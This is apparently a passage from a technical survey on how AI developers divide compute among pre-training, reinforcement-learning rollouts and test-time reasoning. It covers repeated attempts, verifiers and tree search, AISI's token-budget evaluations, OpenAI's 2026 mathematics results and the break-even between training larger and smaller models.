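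total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

For a fixed number of rollouts, using more per problem leaves fewer updates. With 32 problems per batch, 10 million rollouts allow about 39,000 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, but only about 610 at 512. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. When compute was limited, it was best to use few rollouts per problem and many updates. As compute grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30–60% of the time, it reached 512, and going up to 2,048 brought no further benefit.

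On problems that the model solved at most 6% of the time, the best number of rollouts per problem levelled off sooner. Although rare successes take many attempts to find, many of the extra rollouts went to problems where every attempt failed, and the compute was more useful for additional updates on problems the model could solve. More rollouts per problem were worthwhile if the developer wanted at least one success in four attempts on hard problems.

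Large groups of rollouts also help because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. Some problems that the model could solve at the start were unsolved at the end of training. With more rollouts per problem, progress was more even. The number of problems per batch mattered much less on the easier set. The team advises choosing the number of rollouts per problem first, using the smallest batch of problems that keeps training stable, and putting the rest of the compute into updates.

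Grading takes almost no compute when a program compares answers, but it takes more when another large model reads every step. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model under several grading systems with similar total compute. With simple rules as graders, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute to update the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the grader, that share fell to about 44% because the grader used part of the compute.

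It is less clear that this division produces a better model. On separate mathematics tests, runs with a large share of updates usually did best regardless of the grading system. The best scores under the five grading systems ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments also trained only a small set of added parameters and used only two rollouts per problem, so the percentages are a poor guide to large runs.

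### Starting RL before pre-training ends

In all of these calculations, RL starts only after pre-training ends. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early it can start. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and ran RL on copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what Chinchilla's ratio recommends for that size, RL raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by RL. Some RL runs from the earliest copies brought no improvement, depending on the random seed.

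RL alone also raised pass@32, whereas RL after fine-tuning slightly lowered it. The team suggests that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL refined what the model had already learned. When they applied updates from both methods at every step and averaged them, pass@32 was higher than with either method alone or with the usual sequence, but pass@1 was lower.

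Early RL worked less well on competition problems, and the remedy was more relevant text. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times as large. By the 6ND rule, the extra text raised pre-training compute by a fifth, while the larger model quadrupled it. (The larger model still scored higher overall than the original, because it was better before RL.)

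None of this shows that early RL is the best use of a limited compute budget. Even where it works, pre-training on another few billion tokens of text might help more. Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, so they compared how good each method can get, not how much it improves a model per FLOP. Shen and colleagues did hold compute fixed, and starting RL from a weak base gave limited gains in their chess models.

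Other researchers have used RL during pre-training, which gives it far more material than a collection of problems with known answers. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before predicting the next token of ordinary text and earns a reward if the prediction is right. *RLP* (2025) rewards a chain of thought according to how much it improves the prediction. If the correct token has a probability of 1/8 without the reasoning and 1/2 with it, the reward is the difference in log-probability, 1.39. Using RLP in the last phase of pre-training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%.

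The drawback is that this takes far more compute per token of text. Training a model with N parameters on an ordinary token takes 6N FLOP. If the model first writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then learns from them, that adds 800N FLOP, more than 130 times as much. The method therefore has to be applied selectively or bring very large gains. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) describes such methods as an effective warm-up for later RL rather than a replacement for it.

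### From small models to large ones

The chess law covers total budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about a thousand times the upper limit, and the largest models take far more. If the best share of compute for RL kept rising with model size as it did between 50 and 680 million parameters, it would be about 40% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody has tested that figure, and there are good reasons not to base plans on it.

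The law is already less accurate at the edge of its range. When Shen and colleagues predicted the runs of each model size from those of the other sizes, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest. Loss also fell much faster with extra chess games than it does with extra text. The data exponent in the fitted loss formula was 0.68, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The best share depends on the returns to pre-training relative to those of RL, so there is no reason to expect the chess percentages to carry over to language.

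The best choice can temporarily move against the overall trend as compute grows. In the video game where Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size grew unsteadily, it shrank between two of the smallest compute budgets. A developer who ran only those two experiments would have concluded that more compute calls for a smaller network. But Tan and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict how fast their 72-billion-parameter model would learn, so modest extrapolation within one family of models and one subject can work.

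All these studies also count only the compute used in training. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), counting the compute for repeated attempts once the model is in use shifts the best plan towards smaller models trained on more text. Smaller models also need less compute for RL rollouts, so a developer has to decide how the finished model will use compute on each task before settling the split between pre-training and RL.

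## Test-time compute: longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

Once training ends, a model's parameters are fixed, and the only way to get a better answer from it is to have it read and write more tokens. It can reason for longer before answering, attempt the same problem many times, search through partial solutions, or work for hours as an agent, alone or with other agents.

### A longer chain of thought

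A model does about 2N FLOP per token, however hard the question is. If it has to give the product of two six-digit numbers immediately, it must do all the work within the few tokens of the answer. If it writes out the partial products first, it can read them and use them when choosing later tokens. Writing out the steps also gives the model a chance to notice a mistake and try another method.

The drawback of longer reasoning is that it takes more time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A chain of thought with ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as long to write, and extra chips do little to shorten that time.

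### Repeated attempts

Separate attempts can run at the same time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.01 and k is 100, the chance that all the attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so pass@100 is 63.4%. A hundred attempts contain one success on average, but some batches contain two or three and more than a third contain none. It takes 459 attempts to raise the chance of at least one success to 99%.

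The formula applies to one problem at a time, and a test contains problems with very different values of p. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model attempted each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, up to 250 times. It solved 15.9% of them on one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% on a single attempt. If every problem had had a p of 15.9%, ten attempts would have solved 82%. But the model soon solved the easy problems and needed far more attempts for the rest.

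Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved within k attempts, c, often follows the curve c ≈ exp(a × kᵇ), where a and b are negative constants. Fitting this curve to the two SWE-bench figures gives estimates of 32% at 10 attempts, 50% at 100 and 65% at 1,000. In their experiments, the share kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude, except that one family of older models solved no programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

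### Recognising a correct answer

In the example with p = 0.01, the hundred attempts contain about 99 wrong answers. Someone who picks one at random has a 1% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt.

Majority voting, which chooses the most common final answer, needs no outside check. It works well when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and no wrong answer exceeds 5%, a vote of 100 attempts is almost always right. But if 30% of attempts are correct and 40% share the same wrong answer, a vote of 100 is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 almost never. The extra compute makes the result worse because it more reliably selects the model's most common answer, which is wrong in this case.

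The alternative is to use a verifier, which is a program or another model that scores each candidate. With best-of-N selection, the model makes N attempts and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the verifier must be. Suppose again that p is 0.01, and that a verifier accepts 99% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, wrong ones outnumber correct ones five to one, and generating more attempts doesn't change that ratio. For 99% of the accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

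Brown and colleagues measured the resulting gap on competition mathematics. When Llama 3 8B's attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share answered correctly using the best of three selection methods, which relied on votes, a scoring model or both, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the gap. On a set of easier problems, the team read 105 chains of thought that led to the expected answer and found over 90% of them sound, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to recognize.

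Automatic checks can also be faulty. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same solution. Of 122 programming contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct.

### Searching through partial solutions

A verifier that can score incomplete work saves much more compute, because the system can discard a wrong step and keep the correct ones before it. In tree search, the model proposes several first steps, the verifier scores them, and the system extends only the most promising ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 63% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds about 1% of the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds about 4% of the time. If a perfect verifier instead chooses among four candidates at each step, the model writes the same number of steps but the chance of success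 is 83%.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and search tends to turn up wrong solutions that they score highly. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a step-by-step verifier on a public set of human judgements, but even best-of-N selection found such solutions. They then trained a verifier without human labels. They had the model finish the problem many times from each step of a solution, and trained the verifier to predict how often those attempts would succeed.

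The team compared several ways of using test-time compute on competition mathematics problems. On easier problems, having the model revise its first answer several times often worked best, because that answer was usually close to right. Harder problems benefited more from independent attempts or tree search, which explore different approaches. By choosing the method according to difficulty, the team matched the performance of best-of-N selection with about a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question. On the hardest questions, no method helped much. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best method depends on the model, the verifier and the problem's difficulty.

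Models trained with RL to reason at length now do some of this search within one chain of thought, by proposing a step, checking it and backing up if it fails.

### Agents and teams of agents

An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output before deciding what to do next. A long task eventually produces more text than the model can read at once. The agent then has to keep notes in files or replace the older text with a summary (called compaction). In an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*) set the system to compact the text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, so a run could continue for millions of tokens. However, a summary may leave out a detail the agent will need later.

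In a team of agents, one might split a problem into parts and assign them to others, each of which reads only what its own part requires. This saves time only on work that agents can do simultaneously. If 1% of a task has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents finish it at most about 99 times as fast as one. Dividing the work well also requires a way to check the parts, since otherwise one agent's error can spread to the rest.

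McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens helped most on question-and-answer tests. It helped least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment, probably because each new attempt has to repeat the groundwork.

### How performance rises with tokens

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than tests usually allow. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the system told it whether each answer was correct. The last column of the table converts the average gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

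| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
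| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Models have little room to improve on SWE-Bench Pro beyond its usual budget, as McFadyen and colleagues conclude. They conclude the same about Terminal-Bench, but its budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

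On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and performance could even fall. The main scores credit a run with its best submission, as pass@k does, but in an ordinary conversation the user gets whichever answer the model settles on. Scoring the first or last submission instead lowered results on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

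Feedback matters for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. A user who could give that feedback would already know the answer, so the 9.3-point gain is the better guide to ordinary use.

Long tasks also need more tokens because they involve more work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete a task with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. In one simulated cyberattack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

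The number of tokens a model can use affects estimates of how capable it is. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The leading models' horizon also grew about 60% faster over the past year when AISI measured it with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

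Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating growth in token use that comes from larger tasks from growth that comes from spending more on the same task. If a model spends $2 on a job that a person would do for $100, and a later model spends $80 on a job that would cost $4,000, both spend 2% of the human cost, so the later model is doing larger jobs at the same relative cost. If spending on the $100 job instead rises from $2 to $20 to make success more likely, the model is using more compute for the same work. That increase can continue only until the model costs as much as the person.

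Some of AISI's curves were still rising at the largest budgets it tested, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found a plateau for models from every release period it examined. The number of tokens models can use before they plateau has grown over time, though the improvement per token has shown no consistent trend.

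### Beyond the compute used in training

Newer models may plateau later because developers trained them on longer tasks, or because the models have become better at using more compute than they ever had in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls the second ability compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task has this ability if it keeps improving when given up to a million.

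Tillman's definition ignores rare, unusually long tasks in training. It uses a threshold, N, such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each took N FLOP or less. For example, if a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP consists of tasks that take 10¹⁷ FLOP each, plus one that takes 10²¹ FLOP, the long task accounts for 0.1% of the compute, so the threshold remains 10¹⁷ FLOP.

He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, shows how much of the earlier rate of improvement survives past N. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, then at a larger amount of compute C

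performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 50% at N, and the fitted curve rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, so it predicts 60% at 10N. If the model scores 55% instead, the slope is 0.5. If the score stops rising at 20N, the ceiling is 20. The slope and ceiling can differ between subjects, and Tillman expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can more easily check its progress.

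According to Tillman, early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not extrapolate, and developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some subjects. Outsiders can't easily test this claim because companies don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training.

AISI's curves fit his account but don't prove it. They keep rising to 50 million tokens and, for the latest models, beyond 100 million. But AISI counts all the text an agent reads, including text it rereads at every turn. In Microsoft AI's figures for one day of RL, which Lambert reproduces, the median software-engineering rollout took 249 turns. By AISI's count, software work of about that length comes to as much as 16 million tokens. If the leading companies train on tasks at least that long, AISI's largest budgets may be only a few times what the models had in training,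 and the longest training tasks may have used just as many tokens.

Larger runs provide better evidence. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, took even more compute. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the compute cost in the millions of dollars. Attempts of that size can't have been a regular part of training. At $2 million each, eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $16 billion, not far below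 the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on all its research compute in 2026.

So the system succeeded with far more compute than it could normally have had per task in training. This doesn't show how quickly performance improves with compute or where it stops improving. If a model has some chance of solving a problem, more independent attempts with a reliable check make success more likely, even if the model hasn't learned to use more compute well. Measuring how much the teamwork contributed would require comparing the 10,000 agents with 100 or 1,000 on the same problems, and with the same number working separately.

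### Open mathematical problems in 2026

The Navier–Stokes proof was one of a rapid series of mathematical results. In May 2026, an unreleased model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results on long-standing problems. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered a question that had been open for about 90 years, proving that a smoothly moving fluid, as the equations describe it, can develop a singularity in finite time. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

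The September and October results used test-time compute very differently.

| | Navier–Stokes, September | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | All open Millennium Prize problems and a few others | About 4,000 |
| Agents | About 10,000 | Usually one |
| Time | 88 hours, then 17 to write and check a formal proof | Equivalent of about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Estimated cost | Millions of dollars | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
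| Computer-checked proof | Yes | For 42% of the problems |

The October figures come from OpenAI and from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which gives the cost estimate and estimates that a typical result took roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI used a different procedure for a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues assume that this result took far more than three hours.

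OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Of all the problems attempted, about one in eleven produced a result and one in seventeen a full solution. If failed attempts took as much compute as successful ones, the cost per result was about eleven times the cost per attempt, or very roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still a tiny fraction of the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort. Most of this year's progress in mathematics therefore came from a stronger model working for a few hours on each of a great many problems, and little of it came from huge teams of agents.

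The Navier–Stokes case is also a less controlled experiment. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it began the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, with the help of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and had a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer the question about training. Even the rumour alone was useful because it suggested that a solution was within reach, so the 88 hours may understate the time the same system would have needed without it.

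Mathematics suits heavy use of test-time compute because a computer can check a proof. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It almost never accepts a wrong proof, so one success among a million attempts is easy to pick out. Agents can also check intermediate results before building on them, which is especially valuable when proofs depend on one another. For example, the October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results in the same release.

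A checker also lets mathematicians accept a proof before they understand it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes how the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, came with a Lean certificate when almost nobody understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the text unclear. Without such a certificate, specialists have to find the errors themselves. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the release and repaired 14 others.

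Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a system that makes thousands of attempts could find a correct proof of a slightly different and easier claim. People therefore still have to read the statement, though usually not the proof. The statement can be very short. For the result on the zeta function, Leech and colleagues note that it takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, while the paper runs to 199 pages.

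## Trading training compute for test-time compute

A developer can often reach the same score with a large training run and short answers, or with a smaller run and long or repeated answers. Suppose a large model solves a type of problem 60% of the time. A smaller model that succeeds on 17% of attempts reaches the same rate within five attempts, provided the developer has a way to pick out the correct answer. If the large model took ten times as much training compute, and both runs divided compute between parameters and data as the Chinchilla law recommends, the large model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Five attempts by the small model then take about 1.6 times as much compute as one by the large model. The developer saves 90% of the training compute once but uses about 60% more compute on every question.

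### Measured exchange rates

An early measurement of this trade-off comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network suggests moves and a tree search examines where they lead. A larger search uses more test-time compute and usually finds a better move. On a 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and compared networks with different amounts of training. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute, until it needed no search.

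The rate compares multiples of compute rather than absolute amounts. Training happens once and the search happens at every move, so ten times the training compute is far more than fifteen times the compute for one move. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, and suggests that little test-time compute is needed because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

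In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far such trades can go with other methods. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their results, which are converted here from orders of magnitude.

| Method | Largest change in training compute | Largest opposite change in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
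| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row applies to tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can reject wrong answers using almost no compute. Even there, cutting training compute by a factor of a thousand requires a million times as much test-time compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each method to reduce one kind of compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a tenfold increase in test-time compute is often equivalent to a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute.

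These estimates predate models that learn to reason at length through RL. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that early reasoning models did as well on three science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the pre-training compute. That gain comes from both longer answers and the RL that made them useful, so it doesn't show how much pre-training compute test-time compute alone can replace.

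MIRI estimated a newer rate in August 2026 from published test results. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold reduction, although MIRI gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold. The reduction in compute is smaller than the reduction in tokens because each token takes more compute in a larger model. If the larger models have 3.2 times the parameters, a 14-fold reduction in tokens is only about a 4.5-fold reduction in compute. The models come from different developers and dates, so some of the difference may reflect better methods rather than more training.

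### A small model against one fourteen times larger

Snell and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models extra test-time compute on competition mathematics, and compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer. The large model took 14 times as much compute both to train and to run. To make the totals equal, the team could multiply the small model's test-time compute by

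M + 3(M − 1)/R

M is the ratio of the models' sizes, and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number of pre-training tokens. The 3 is there because each token takes three times as much compute in training as in use.

| R | Extra test-time compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

The compute saved by training the small model can be used to answer questions, but the more questions it answers, the less of that compute is available for each. With heavy use, the small model has little advantage beyond using less compute per token.

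The team sorted the questions into five levels by how often the small model solved them. On the three easier levels, and sometimes on the fourth, the small model with extra test-time compute generally outperformed the larger model when use was light. The larger model often did better on the two hardest levels, and heavier use also favored it. Substituting test-time compute for a larger model failed on the hardest level, where the small model rarely found a correct answer and 258 times the compute would mostly produce more wrong answers.

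The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. The larger model had only one attempt, though a few more might have helped it too. It was also trained on the same amount of text as the small one. Splitting the extra compute between parameters and text, in line with the Chinchilla law, would have produced a better model to compare against.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* later reported that, with carefully chosen search methods, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. But *Kinetics* (2025), which covers models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, argues that such comparisons greatly overestimate small models, because they don't count the computation for attention or the time chips spend fetching data from memory. For every new token, the chip has to reread stored information about all the earlier ones. In long chains of thought, this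 takes more resources than the parameters do, and it doesn't shrink in proportion to the model. Test-time compute was therefore more effective on models above a certain size than on smaller ones.

How much modern reasoning models gain from test-time compute also depends on the task. MIRI compared two models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train, and it scored higher on every test at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of handling customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage in gain per token tended to be greater on harder tests, which fits Snell and colleagues' finding that longer answers are a poor substitute for training where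 the model is weakest.

### The break-even number of questions

The total compute over a model's life is

total = 6ND + 2N × t × k × Q

where t is the number of tokens per attempt, k the number of attempts per question and Q the number of questions. (RL is left out here. It would add to the one-off part.)

For example, a developer could train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or use ten times the compute to train a model with 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. Suppose the larger model answers a question in 2,000 tokens and the smaller one needs 14 times as many to do equally well, the ratio from MIRI's data. The larger model then uses 8.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per question, and the smaller one uses 3.9 × 10¹⁵.

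| Questions | Smaller model, 28,000 tokens each | Larger model, 2,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1.7 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

For a million questions, answering takes almost no compute compared with training, and the larger model takes ten times as much in total. For ten billion questions, the smaller model takes nearly three times as much. The break-even point is the extra training compute divided by the saving per question:

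5.3 × 10²⁴ / 3.0 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 billion questions

A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that point in 17 days. Fewer tasks are needed when each one is longer. If the larger model wrote 2 million tokens per task, as an agent might, and the ratio of 14 still held, 1.7 million tasks would be enough.

The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing compute between training and use. According to Epoch AI, if ten times the training compute saves a factor of ten at test time, a developer should spend equal amounts on the two. One that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on answering questions could switch to 10 and 10 and get the same results with a fifth of the compute. More generally, suppose a 1% increase in training compute allows a cut of r% in test-time compute. At the best split these two changes cancel out, so

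training compute = r × test-time compute

In the worked example, ten times the training compute reduces the compute per question by a factor of 4.4, so r is about 0.65 and the best share for training is 39%. At ten billion questions, training takes up 40% of the larger model's total compute, almost exactly the best share, but only 1.5% of the smaller model's. This is a sign that the developer should have trained the smaller model more.

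The rule holds only while developers can keep trading between training and test-time compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* estimates that this range often spans a few orders of magnitude, beyond which adding more of one kind of compute saves less and less of the other. A developer also has to choose the model before knowing how many people will use it.

### Smaller models trained on more text

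The larger model in the example isn't necessarily the best choice for heavy use either, because extra training compute can be used for more text instead of more parameters. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute across training and use combined. The Chinchilla problem was to find the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

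The corrected Chinchilla formula shows what this involves. All three models below have Chinchilla's loss of 1.974.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.35 × 10¹¹ |

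Halving the model's size takes 30% more training compute and halves the compute for every token it generates. This saves compute overall once users have generated more than about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the size again takes four times as much training compute and saves compute overall only after another 66 trillion tokens or so. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, however much data it was trained on.

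Sardana and colleagues' own examples use the original Chinchilla constants. They found that if a model will process 2 trillion tokens in use, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text would match the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model with 17% less total compute. For 10 trillion tokens of use and the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model, the best choice was a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saved 28%.

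The savings can be much larger in money than in FLOP. Chips may use as little as 1% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 40–60% in training, so each FLOP costs more. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of use, the Chinchilla recipe takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the recipe that minimizes FLOP, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. If a FLOP in use costs 50 times as much as a FLOP in training, the earlier break-even point falls from 1.7 billion questions to about 35 million.

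To check that small models keep learning from so much text, the team trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest, and at up to 1,000 for larger ones. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts, so the table above probably understates how much text the smallest model would need.

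Developers have moved in this direction. MIRI found that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla law would recommend for their training compute.

### Planning for repeated attempts

Sardana and colleagues assumed that each request takes the same number of tokens whatever the size of the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* also lets the developer choose the number of attempts, k, by adding a term to the Chinchilla formula:

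L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᶜ

L now measures how unlikely the model is to solve a task within k attempts, and G and c are constants fitted to the data. With a fixed test-time budget, k is inversely proportional to N, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. Making the model smaller still increases the parameter term, but now also reduces the last term. The best model is therefore smaller than under the Chinchilla law, and is trained on more text with the same training compute.

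The team tested the idea with 106 small models, each under a billion parameters. In one comparison, two models had the same training compute and the same test-time budget. One had 37 million parameters, was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts. The other had 455 million parameters, was trained at close to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters and could make only two. On LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, the smaller model succeeded 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%.

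Heavily trained small models won on all eight tasks, but some of these wins mean little. On five tasks, the comparison model had 901 million parameters and, by the 6ND rule, was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, well below Chinchilla's ratio. On three, neither model succeeded more than 1.5% of the time. Models trained on a lot of text are harder to fine-tune, but the small models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. It shrank on one set of science questions, where the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%. The experiments didn't include RL.

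The method also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, and it leaves out the compute used by attention, which *Kinetics* found to matter most for small models. So the case for planning around repeated attempts is strongest for short tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. For chat, the ordinary savings from running a smaller model are a better reason to train it on more text.

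### Turning long answers into training data

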